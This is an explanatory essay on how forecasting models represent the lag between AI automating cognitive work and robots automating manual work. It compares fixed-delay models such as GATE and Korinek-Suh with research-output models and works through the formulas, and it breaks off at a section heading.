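# Modelling robotics progress: a fixed delay after cognitive automation, or an output of AI-automated research

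## What the robotics lag is and how a model can represent it

The robotics lag is the time between when AI can do nearly all desk work and when machines can do nearly all manual work. Most forecasters expect desk work to be automated first, but they disagree about how long manual work will take to follow, with guesses ranging from a few years to many decades. They also disagree about how a model should represent the delay. Some modellers assume a fixed number of years. Others treat robotics as a technology that improves faster when more researchers work on it, and ask what happens once those researchers are millions of copies of AI systems.

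The length of the lag matters for both physical growth and safety. While it lasts, people still have to build the factories, wire the buildings and repair the power stations. Once it ends, machines could make more machines without human labour, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how that loop could lead to very fast physical growth. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could mine, build and repair everything they run on. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks AI would need that self-sufficiency before it could drive humanity extinct. Lee, who writes about AI and self-driving cars, thinks it is much further off than Cotra does.

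### Two dates and the gap between them

Cognitive automation is the point at which AI can do nearly all work that a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Physical automation is the point at which machines can do nearly all manual work at a competitive cost and exist in sufficient numbers. With T_cognitive and T_physical for the two dates, the lag is

L = T_physical − T_cognitive

If cognitive automation came in 2032 and physical automation in 2041, the lag L would be nine years. These dates are illustrative, as neither event has happened. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects AI to transform physical production but reports that his attempts to automate his own job have so far failed.

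Remote work is a convenient boundary between cognitive and physical automation because researchers can measure it. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates what fraction of tasks people can do remotely and how easily remote work can substitute for the rest. The economy could grow a great deal during the lag, before robots can do the remaining tasks. It doubles in the paper's most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in one that the author finds more likely.

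The boundary between cognitive and physical work is unclear, though. People already fly drones and perform surgery from a distance. If that counts as remote work, an AI that can do all remote work can also operate machines, and the software that moves a robot's arm counts as cognitive. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson's study of how quickly AI might come to do all cognitive work, uses this broad definition. It counts everything the human brain does on a job as cognitive, including a plumber's second-by-second choice of actions. Under this definition, only the robots' bodies and their manufacture can cause a lag. A forecaster who thinks of cognitive work as emails and spreadsheets will date cognitive automation earlier and so get a longer lag, perhaps from identical beliefs about the world. The safest course is to keep robot control as a separate item within the lag, and to let it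 take zero years if it arrives with the rest of cognitive automation.

Only the definition of physical automation mentions quantity. Davidson also distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that exists in enough copies to take it over, but in his simulations a shortage of computing power to run the copies rarely holds automation back. By contrast, Forethought points out that even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends.

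### One job, taken apart

Most manual jobs include some cognitive tasks. *Electricians*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, lists installing wiring and using hand tools to replace equipment, but also reading blueprints, identifying faults, following building regulations and directing other workers.

When a motor stops working, an electrician decides which tests to run, holds a meter's probes against the terminals, reads the result, works out what has failed, and replaces the motor. Someone on a video call could choose the tests, interpret the reading and pick the repair, but placing the probes and replacing the motor require a fairly capable body on site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics mentions components of up to 50 pounds and work in cramped spaces. It also says that maintaining old buildings is often harder than wiring new ones because the wires are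 harder to reach.

After cognitive automation but before physical automation, an electrician's job would probably be split between an AI and a human helper. The AI could look through the helper's camera, diagnose the fault and explain which screw to turn. Electricians now spend four or five years as apprentices, and much of what they learn is judgement that the AI could supply. Forethought expects such AI-directed human labour to come before autonomous factories, since it requires only cognitive advances, and guesses that it could raise physical output about tenfold. That figure is the product of several rough estimates, including one for office workers moving into manual jobs. Even if the gain were much smaller, demand for robots would depend partly on how well people perform under AI direction.

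Binder's longer essay *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* divides work in a similar way across the heavy-industry occupations that an economy of self-reproducing machines would need. It takes activities from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation does, and weights them by the number of people who perform them. More than half of the work either disappears or could go to a remote worker. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things, and the remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. The categories are the essay's own, and the sample leaves out most services, including nursing and childcare, so the split does not apply to the whole labour market. If it is roughly right for industry, the hard part of physical automation is about a third of the tasks.

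### Which robot counts

Suppose again that cognitive automation comes in 2032. In 2034 a laboratory shows a robot that can do an electrician's manual work. By 2039 the robot costs less than the electrician, and by 2046 there are enough robots to replace most electricians. The lag is two years, seven years or fourteen, depending on which event the forecaster chose as the endpoint.

Real technologies reach different milestones years apart. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that people switch between very different time scales when they make predictions. He distinguishes four, and allows ten to twenty years for the first alone, in which a new research idea reaches a solid laboratory demonstration. Human researchers set that pace, so the figure is weak evidence about how fast things would go with AI researchers. But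 the distinction is a very good warning against confusing endpoints. For example, Lee thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now has technology that basically works, but that it will still need years to reach the point where most taxis are driverless.

Much of the work of making a capable robot cheap is dull engineering. Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades. Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when Lee visited the company six years earlier. It has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance labour and thin profits.

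The length of the lag also depends on the fleet size used to mark its end. Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion economical robots, while Binder expects production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years of human-level AI. They disagree about speed, but their estimates also use different starting points and fleet sizes.

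The word "nearly" allows for some tasks that still need people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of industrial tasks even if human-level AI controlled them. These are mainly work done by feel in places nobody can see into, and routing flexible things such as cables. Binder argues that such tasks matter little at first, because if people must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers. Lee would reply that the remaining tasks are scattered across the world, and if a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. This seems a fair objection to Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to support an AI civilisation. It is a much weaker objection to using 95% of manual work as the threshold for dating physical automation, since billions of people would still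 be around to do the rest.

### Control software, robot bodies and build-out

A large robot fleet requires control software, robot bodies and a build-out. Control software turns what a robot senses into what it does next, from planning a repair to adjusting its grip. Robot bodies are the arms, hands, sensors, motors and batteries, which must be strong, durable and cheap enough for the work. The build-out is the period of manufacturing and installing robots once workable designs exist.

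Cotra asks whether humanoid robots are not useful today because of their hardware or their software, and leans towards software. Lee agrees that control is lacking but gives more weight to hands, touch and durability. Remote operation offers a partial test, since a person controls the robot in place of its software. If the operator can get the robot to load a dishwasher, the hardware is good enough for that task. A failure is less informative, because present-day remote control is clumsy and the headset may be the cause.

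Build-out needs separate treatment because it would take time even if software and bodies were already perfect. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* makes this point, then examines how fast production has grown after past surges in demand and which components would run out first for five kinds of machine, from drones to humanoids. Binder's essay also separates the delay caused by not knowing what to build from the delay caused by having too few robots. Binder expects the shortage of robots to slow growth by several years and not knowing what to build to add little.

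The three parts overlap and depend on each other, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately and add them up. Engineers can improve a design while factories produce the previous version, which is why Binder thinks most of the design work can be done during the build-out. Working robots also produce data that can improve the control software. The dependence can also cause delay, because companies have had little reason to develop a rugged general-purpose body while no software could use it.

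### Why thinking work should come first

The usual argument for a lag starts with data. People who work at computers produce documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that developers can use to train AI. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel as they tighten a bolt, and Forethought notes that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Some evidence suggests that this lack of data is what currently limits robots. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, citing work by Epoch AI, reports that the largest models for robotic manipulation use roughly 1% of the training compute of leading models in other fields, and that the scarce input appears to be data.

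Trials are also cheaper on a computer. A program that fails can run again a second later, on thousands of machines at once, at almost no cost. When a robot fails, it may have dropped or broken something, and someone has to put everything back before the next attempt. Robots also have to cope with friction, wear, dust and bad lighting, which don't affect work done on a computer. Forethought adds that AI research, the cognitive work that matters most for further AI progress, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does.

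These reasons reflect an old observation called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) describes the general pattern that how hard a task is for people is at best a weak guide to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Machines have been slow to master the movement and perception that people find easy. The paradox gives a reason to expect physical tasks to be automated after cognitive ones, but it doesn't indicate how many years later, and the photograph example shows that a long-standing gap can close.

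Binder disputes how much of this would still hold once AI reaches human level. He argues that doing every remote job already requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to learn on the job, and that a system with those abilities could learn to run a machine much as a person does. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* adds that a grasp or a fine adjustment lasts only a second or two, so a fleet of arms, or a simulator, could practise it a huge number of times. If Binder is right, the arguments about data and the ease of running trials apply less well after cognitive automation than they do now. But those arguments concern control software, and robots would still have to be built at scale, for which Binder allows several years. The case for some lag is therefore strong, but the case for a long one has to rest on robot bodies, factories, or doubts about how well office skills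 transfer to physical work.

### A delay the modeller supplies, or one the model calculates

A builder's timetable might allow six months for planning permission and calculate the bricklaying time from the number of bricklayers. Hiring more bricklayers shortens the bricklaying but not the six months. Economists would call the six months exogenous, or set from outside the model, because the builder enters the figure directly and nothing else in the timetable can change it. The bricklaying time is endogenous, or determined inside the model, because it depends on other quantities.

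In a fixed-lag model, AI research cannot shorten the robotics lag. The modeller may enter the lag directly, as a set number of years after cognitive automation, or indirectly, through other assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes the indirect approach. Its steadily growing computing power crosses one threshold for cognitive work after about 11.5 years and another for physical work after about 92.1. The model calculates the delay from the difficulty gap and the pace of computing growth, both of which the modeller chose and AI research cannot alter.

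In a research-output model, robots improve as a result of research effort, AI labour and investment add to that effort, and the lag is however long the necessary improvement takes. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) models cognitive automation this way. In its best-guess scenario, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to take over 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to take over all of them, if human investment alone drives progress. This falls to about 5 years when the partly capable AI also helps with research on software and chips and adds to economic growth. The whole difference comes from letting AI contribute to its own further progress, which a fixed delay rules out.

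Davidson's model does not cover robots, and it leaves out data and deployment delays, which both matter a great deal for physical machines. It also relies on outside assumptions, since Davidson sets the growth of human investment himself and estimates from past data how much improvement each addition to research brings. A research-output model of robotics would need similar figures, and they could be as hard to defend as a guess that the lag is ten years. A modeller can also combine the two structures, for example by calculating the progress of control software from research effort while allowing a fixed number of years to build factories.

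## Models that set the delay from outside

### A constant number of years

The simplest fixed-lag model adds a constant to the date of cognitive automation:

T_physical = T_cognitive + L

The forecaster picks L, the lag between cognitive and physical automation, perhaps by asking roboticists or by looking at how long earlier machines took to spread. If L is nine years, moving cognitive automation from 2032 to 2040 moves physical automation from 2041 to 2049. A forecaster who is unsure can give L a range, say 4 to 20 years, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't change the model's structure. The model would use the same L even if ten million AI systems started work on robot hands in 2032.

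A single number also covers control software, robot bodies and the build-out, so two people who both write "ten years" may disagree about every part of it. And the formula gives the same delay whether cognitive automation comes in 2030 or 2050, although robots would have had twenty more years of ordinary progress by 2050.

Some economists avoid choosing a value for L by ending their model before robots matter. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulates the economy up to 2030 and lets AI directly affect only cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, not manual ones such as construction and electrical work. The model has no rapid advances in robotics, and the economists say this is largely why they stop at 2030. In effect, they assume that robots take over no extra manual work before then.

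That seems reasonable for a four-year forecast, but the most extreme scenario shows why it would be hard to extend. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and wages in the other occupations are 34% higher than they would have been without AI. If electricians earned a third more, there would be a much larger reward for building a robot electrician, but the model doesn't let anyone respond to that incentive.

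### Two thresholds and one growing input

A second kind of fixed-lag model starts from difficulty instead of years. Suppose that automation depends on one input, usually computing power, and that this input grows at a steady rate g. If Q0 is today's amount, the amount after t years is

Q(t) = Q0 × e^(g × t)

Machines can take over cognitive work when Q reaches a threshold C, and physical work when it reaches a higher threshold P. Solving for the two dates, counted in years from today, gives

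T_cognitive = ln(C / Q0) / g

T_physical = ln(P / Q0) / g

and subtracting the first from the second gives the lag:

L = ln(P / C) / g

The lag depends only on how many times harder physical work is than cognitive work and on how fast the input grows, not on today's amount of computing power. It is fairly insensitive to the difficulty ratio, because the formula takes that ratio's logarithm. Making physical work ten times harder adds 2.3/g years, whether it was previously a hundred or a million times harder than cognitive work. The lag is more sensitive to the growth rate, since halving g doubles the lag.

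The dates of 11.5 and 92.1 years in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* come from this kind of calculation. The paper, by Marc Bara, starts from a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers can do any job given enough computing power and no kind of work needs an especially large amount to automate. Bara assumes that physical work needs more. The numerical example has one cognitive task and one physical task, which count equally towards output. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for the cognitive task and 10^21 for the physical one. People supply a billion hours of work a year, so the thresholds are 10^23 and 10^30 FLOP a year. Computing power starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and, with g at 0.2, grows by about 22% annually.

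To automate the cognitive task, computing power has to grow tenfold. To automate the physical task, it has to grow a hundred-million-fold:

T_cognitive = ln(10) / 0.2 = 11.5 years

T_physical = ln(100,000,000) / 0.2 = 92.1 years

L = ln(10,000,000) / 0.2 = 80.6 years

The 80-year lag depends as much on the choice of 0.2 for g as on the gap in difficulty between the two tasks. If g were 1, machines could do the cognitive task after 2.3 years and the physical task after 18.4, a lag of about 16 years with the same gap in difficulty. That gap is a factor of ten million, or a little over 23 doublings, so the lag is about 23 times the doubling time of computing power.

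Modellers can choose from widely different real growth rates. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) mentions two. Under Moore's law, the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years, while the computing power used in leading AI systems had been doubling roughly every six months. Neither is quite the quantity in Bara's example, which is the world's total capacity for running AI, but putting each into the formula shows how much depends on the growth rate.

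| Growth of the input | Doubling time | Lag for a ten-million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example, g = 0.2 | 3.5 years | 81 years |
| Moore's law, g = 0.35 | 2 years | 46 years |
| Faster growth, g = 1 | 8 months | 16 years |
| Leading AI systems, g = 1.39 | 6 months | 12 years |

The gap between the two dates is more informative than the dates themselves. A billion hours a year is the work of about half a million full-time employees, a small economy. If the workforce were a thousand times larger, both thresholds would be a thousand times higher and both dates would be about 35 years later. The lag would still be 80.6 years, because the size of the workforce, like Q0, drops out of the formula.

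Bara also considers cases in which the second date never comes. Some essential physical task might be impossible to automate with any amount of computing power, which makes P infinite. Or computing power might level off before it reaches P, at a level that in the example lies between 10^23 and 10^30 FLOP a year. In either case, people go on doing the physical task permanently and, because it accounts for half of output, they keep half of all income. This is the paper's main result, because it differs from Restrepo's original model, in which workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore produce any robotics lag from zero to infinite, depending on the value the modeller chooses for P.

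Bara's general equations allow for improvement in robots, since the computing power each task requires can change over time before settling at a final value. The worked example holds this requirement constant, so it includes no robotics progress, even though Bara writes that physical tasks are limited by "human labor and robotics progress". If better methods instead reduced the computing power required for physical work at a rate of 0.2 a year, the threshold would fall while available computing power rose. They would meet after 46 years instead of 92, for a lag of about 35 years. A model in which that rate of decline is chosen by hand is still a fixed-lag model. It becomes a research-output model only if the requirement falls faster when more researchers, human or AI, work on reducing it.

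### A spread of task difficulties

A model with two thresholds treats all physical work as equally hard, but a robot that can move boxes around a warehouse may be far from able to pull cable through an old wall. Korinek and Suh replace the thresholds with a range of tasks ordered by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs to do the task. An "automation index" rises through the range at a fixed rate, and machines can do every task below it. The modeller sets the index's growth rate and how tasks are distributed across the range, and these determine the share of tasks that machines can do at any time.

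The end date depends most on the tail of the distribution, meaning the hardest tasks. Korinek and Suh compare two shapes. In one, task difficulty has an upper limit, as one might expect if the human brain has limited computing capacity, and the index passes that limit on a definite date. In the other, the tail is infinite, so machines take over more and more of the work but never all of it.

Korinek and Suh turn these shapes into simulations that all start with about 61% of tasks automated. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the tail is endless, and each year machines become able to do 1% of the remaining tasks. In the "baseline AGI" scenario, the tail ends and machines can do everything after 20 years, or after 5 years in an "aggressive" version. Both time spans are inputs, which they took from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

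Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether "nearly all" tasks should mean 95% or 99%. In the 20-year scenario, machines take over about two percentage points of all tasks each year, so going from 95% to 99% takes about two years and the choice hardly matters. With the endless tail, the remaining share has to shrink from 5% to 1% at 1% a year:

ln(5 / 1) / 0.01 = 161 years

The last few tasks take longer to automate than most forecasters allow for automating everything. A model with an endless tail of remaining tasks therefore has no defined robotics lag until someone decides how many of them to ignore.

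Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario, which they call a bout of automation, comes closest to describing a robotics lag. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, for example because AI automates cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. If those remaining tasks are manual, the scenario describes an economy during the lag. Wages collapse at first because there are many displaced workers and too little capital for them to work with. Wages start to rise again around year nine, once capital has built up and workers are again scarce in the tasks that only people can do.

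The tail in that scenario shrinks by the same 1% a year, so it would take 230 years to fall to a tenth of its size. Korinek and Suh chose 1% because it reproduces ordinary economic growth of about 2% a year, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate for robots. They suggest that tasks could also be in the tail for legal or cultural reasons. Their equations treat a job that no robot can do the same way as a job that the law reserves for people, though a burst of AI research would presumably affect those two obstacles very differently.

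The paper doesn't calculate separate dates for cognitive and manual work, but it suggests how to do so. A modeller could give each kind of job its own spread of difficulties and let the same index rise through all of them. If C95 is the complexity below which 95% of cognitive tasks lie, and P95 is the same point for manual tasks, the lag is

L = ln(P95 / C95) / g

This is the two-threshold formula again, with points on two curves instead of two single tasks. Korinek and Suh think that advances in robotics will probably let AI affect non-routine manual jobs in much the same way as cognitive ones, which would put the two curves close together and make the lag short. They cite a single robotics paper from 2022 in support and don't quantify the claim.

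Two of their extensions nearly let the lag respond to events. One allows for tasks that become automatable before the necessary equipment exists. Their example is computing power, but robots would work the same way. People keep doing the job until firms have built enough machines, and firms invest heavily in those machines because they earn the highest return, so the length of the build-out depends on investment. In the other extension, AI takes over research and raises productivity throughout the economy, and output can approach infinity within a finite time. Yet the automation index still rises at its original rate, so AI researchers could multiply the world's output many times over without bringing forward the date at which a machine can wire a house.

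### GATE, where investment moves the date

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) makes the pace of automation depend on investment. The model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is Epoch AI's simulation of how AI and the world economy affect each other. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. These add to "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. An imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on each part to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

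So the modeller no longer sets g directly, but still sets how difficult the tasks are. At the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and the share doesn't rise until the effective compute used in training reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, until AI can do everything at 10^36.5 FLOP. The computing power needed to replace a worker also rises with difficulty, and is a billion times greater for the hardest task than for the easiest. Investment can change how soon training reaches a given level of effective compute, but not the share of tasks AI can do at that level.

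According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE's range of tasks includes all economically useful work, cognitive and physical, but the model doesn't specify which tasks AI will do first. It also leaves out obstacles specific to particular tasks, and the documentation gives the example of physical work that needs robots. In the article announcing the model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI concedes that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for human labour in every task, when in practice AI would need equipment such as robots.

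GATE therefore doesn't produce a robotics lag, but a user can derive one by assuming that the hardest third of the tasks is physical work. At the default settings, effective compute has to grow roughly 170-fold between the end of the cognitive tasks and the end of the physical ones. By the estimate in Epoch AI's documentation, current trends multiply training compute by 100,000 in a decade. At that pace, the 170-fold increase would take about four and a half years. If heavier investment made compute grow twice as fast in logarithmic terms, the same 170-fold increase would take a little over two years.

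The *GATE* paper acknowledges that economic incentives can change the timing of automation but not the fixed order of tasks. Even if manual labour became extremely valuable, the planner couldn't pay for robotics research. It could only buy more computing power and automate every easier task first.

Users can change more than thirty settings in total. In Epoch AI's experience, the most important are the two that link compute to automation and the ones that determine how much research spending improves chips and algorithms. Some of those that bear on the timing are these:

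| Setting | Default | Suggested range | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | How far away full automation is |
| Share of the remaining distance over which automation happens | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | Whether tasks fall to AI gradually or in a rush |
| Returns to scale in chip research | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | How much extra research spending speeds up better chips |
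| Steepness of the cost of expanding compute quickly | 4 | 3 to 5 | How far money can hurry the supply of chips |
| Ease of substituting one task for another | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | How much the unautomated tasks hold back output |

GATE has no setting for the price of robots, the number of robots or the amount of robotics research. Ordinary capital such as machinery costs more when the economy builds it quickly, but AI can do a physical task in GATE without waiting for the machinery. The closest a user can come to removing robots is to turn on an optional cap on the share of tasks AI will ever be able to do. A cap of 80% permanently leaves the other 20% to people. The user can't specify that robots will do those tasks later, at a speed that depends on how much effort goes into automating them.

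The GATE paper acknowledges this omission and calls the difference between manual and cognitive tasks "likely to be particularly consequential", because AI has made slower progress with physical work. The modellers left it out because it would slow down the computation and they had no good measurements to base it on. The omission probably also distorts the model's investment predictions. At the default settings, GATE immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI presents as an unrealistic result of the model's limitations. A planner who expects computing power alone to automate plumbing and nursing has a much stronger reason to buy chips early than one who knows that robots are also needed.

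### Reasons to fix the delay, and what it costs

A fixed delay is easy to inspect. Anyone who disagrees with a nine-year lag, or with a ten-million-fold gap in difficulty, can put in another number and work out the answer on paper. GATE needs a computer to search for the planner's best choices, and the search sometimes fails. In its guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI advises users to check whether a surprising result persists when they change the settings slightly, and recommends the model more for understanding general patterns than for its numbers. If a model with more than thirty settings is reliable only for general patterns, adding several guessed settings for robotics may not make it much more accurate.

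There is also some evidence that a fixed gap and a steady growth rate can produce a good forecast. The GATE paper cites Hans Moravec's 1976 estimate that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times as much processing power as the computer vision systems of the day. Closing that gap would take between 20 and 21 doublings. At one doubling every two years, machines would catch up in about 40 years, around 2016, which is roughly when computer vision became good. This is impressive for such a simple method, but it is one success, picked out afterwards, and it concerns seeing rather than handling things. Researchers also invented better vision methods during those forty years, and the calculation includes only the growth in processing power.

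Perhaps the best argument for a fixed delay is that robotics has long been slow, often for reasons that nobody modelled. Brooks's ten to twenty years from idea to solid laboratory demonstration already includes broken parts, failed designs and funding that ran out. A delay taken from history therefore includes setbacks that a modeller building up the lag from its components would probably forget. Korinek and colleagues give a related reason for doubting that AI-automated research will bring rapid change. In their simulations, AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research itself still depends on physical tasks. However, they call this estimate a probable lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation feed each other.

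History is a poor guide to the lag because it records progress made by human researchers alone, and the lag begins when machines can do research too. In Bara's example, machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years, which presumably includes designing chips, writing control software and planning robotics experiments. Yet computing power keeps growing at 22% a year for another eighty years, the same rate as when people designed the chips. AI research may help less than enthusiasts hope, but it is hard to believe that it would make no difference for eighty years.

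Computing power may also be the wrong input for the formula. If it were holding robots back, developers would presumably use as much of it as they could get, but manipulation models use only about 1% of the training compute of leading models. Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't seem to be the obstacle. A robot that lacks data on how to hold a wet glass gains very little when the world's computing power passes 10^30 FLOP a year. It would gain more from someone deciding to collect that data, and both money and AI labour could bring that decision forward. GATE also leaves out data, and its authors note that the omission may matter most for tasks that involve physical experiments.

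A fixed delay is easier to defend for steps that take time no matter how much anyone knows. Epoch AI's documentation cites a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. AI managers might shorten that somewhat, but concrete would still have to set and equipment would still have to arrive. A modeller could reasonably assume a fixed delay of a couple of years for building a first robot factory. A fixed delay is harder to defend for designing the robot, because that is research, and far more researchers would be available to do it after cognitive automation.

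## Models that make robotics an output of research

If designing a robot is research, a model needs a rule for how much faster the design improves when more researchers work on it. Economists call such a rule a research production function. It turns research inputs and the present level of a technology into that technology's rate of improvement. Applied to robots, a common version is

dR/dt = R^(1−b) × X^k

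R is the level of robotics technology and dR/dt is how fast it rises. X is the research input, meaning all the people, AI systems and experiments used to improve robots. b measures diminishing returns to research, and k measures how much adding researchers in parallel helps.

The roles of b and k are easier to see after dividing both sides by R, which gives the percentage rate of improvement:

(dR/dt) / R = X^k / R^b

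If b is 0, a team of constant size improves robots by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team's yearly percentage improvement halves each time robots become twice as good, because the easy improvements are gone. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if k is 1, but raises it by only 41% if k is 0.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

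*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies this equation to technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI research could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they expect robotics to benefit. A model of the robotics lag needs the same equation for robots alone, where R has no natural unit. R could be measured as the hours of manual work that a thousand dollars' worth of robot can do, which would combine skill, durability and price. The equation covers only the technology, so a modeller still has to allow for the build-out.

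### From research effort to a number of years

The following illustrative derivation of the lag combines the standard equation with a simple assumption about what happens when cognitive automation occurs. The numbers are examples.

Let X0 be the research input just before cognitive automation. Let L0 be the number of years that robots would still need to become good enough for nearly all manual work if research input stayed at X0. Rearranging the production function puts technology on one side and research on the other:

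R^(b−1) dR = X^k dt

The left side of the equation adds up to a fixed total between present robots and good enough ones, however fast progress is. If the input stays at its old level X0, the right side adds X0^k each year, so over L0 years the total is L0 × X0^k.

Now let research input jump m-fold at cognitive automation, as AI systems join the work, and then grow at rate g. After t years the input is m × X0 × e^(g × t). Adding up its contributions over L years, setting the sum equal to the required total and cancelling X0^k gives

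m^k × (e^(k × g × L) − 1) / (k × g) = L0

and solving for L gives the lag:

L = ln(1 + k × g × L0 / m^k) / (k × g)

With k = 0.75, a tenfold jump in research input initially makes robotics progress 10^0.75, or 5.6, times faster, which is the research speed-up at that moment. If robots were 40 years away at the old pace, they would take 7.1 years at this speed. Continued growth in research input of about 22% a year (g = 0.2) cuts that to 4.8 years.

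| Jump in research input (m) | Lag if k = 0.75 | Lag if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 years | 17.9 years |
| 10-fold | 4.8 years | 10.3 years |
| 100-fold | 1.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 0.2 years | 2.3 years |

The lag depends only weakly on how much work is left. If robots were 80 years away at the old pace instead of 40, the lag in the tenfold example would rise from 4.8 years to 7.6, because research input keeps growing and the later work gets done faster.

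The number b enters the formula only through L0. The faster robotics research gets harder, the more years the remaining improvements would take at the old pace. A forecaster who estimates L0 directly, for example by asking roboticists, needs to make sure they assume constant research input, because most people asked how long something will take probably assume that funding and the number of researchers will keep rising.

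Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models AI software in much the same way. It starts with the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, and the returns to research then determine whether progress accelerates or slows down. In the robotics version, however, the growth rate g has to come from outside robotics, because a better robot hand doesn't directly produce more AI research labour the way better AI software does.

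*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines what happens without that growth. In its model, AI research needs a growing supply of automated labour, because a fixed population of researchers can't sustain exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. Closing a robotics lag doesn't require sustained growth, since robots only have to reach a certain level once. In the tenfold example, a fixed population of AI researchers would still reach that level in 7.1 years.

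### The penalty for working in parallel

Estimates of k vary enough to change the lag severalfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and cite some evidence that the true value is above 0.5. At 0.75, a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress about 30 times. *GATE* starts from a central estimate of 0.4 for chip research, at which the same increase speeds up progress only about six times. It then lowers the value to 0.14 to adjust for human research input.

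The penalty may be smaller for AI researchers than for human ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a finding by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent penalty comes from a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession recruits less able ones. A developer who runs another million copies of an AI system gets a million equally able researchers, so k would be closer to 1.

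A bigger problem is that these estimates come from periods in which the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year. Applying them to a millionfold increase, which is about 20 doublings, assumes that the twentieth doubling would speed up progress by the same proportion as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it. They choose that amount so that adding researchers today helps as much as it does in the original equation with k = 0.75. With ten million times as much research effort, progress in this version is about 13 times faster. The original equation would make it nearly 180,000 times faster, before ideas got any harder to find.

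In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at any moment, and that this limit depends on the tools for dividing up and recombining the work. Trammell's example is a factory that wants to make robots more efficiently. However many engineers join today, the factory won't be twice as productive in ten minutes, because someone has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting engineers test many changes at once.

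Adding Trammell's ceiling to the lag formula limits both m and g. If robotics can absorb only 20 times its earlier research input, a thousandfold increase in AI labour counts as a 20-fold increase. With the ceiling rising by 22% a year and k at 0.75, the lag is 3.3 years instead of less than three months. After the initial jump, adding more AI researchers makes no difference unless they work on raising the ceiling.

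Trammell distinguishes three outcomes for a technology that helps to improve itself. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to allow ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Only the ceiling's near-term height matters much for the robotics lag. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises, and proposes measuring this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem.

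Trammell also points out that the ceiling may rise sharply when AI takes over research. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their complete notes, while human colleagues need years of training to come close to this. But some steps have to happen in order. If a robot hand needs ten redesigns, and each takes three months to build and test, the work takes two and a half years however many designers there are. The lag formula has no such minimum, so a result of a few months is suspect.

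### Experiments as a bottleneck input

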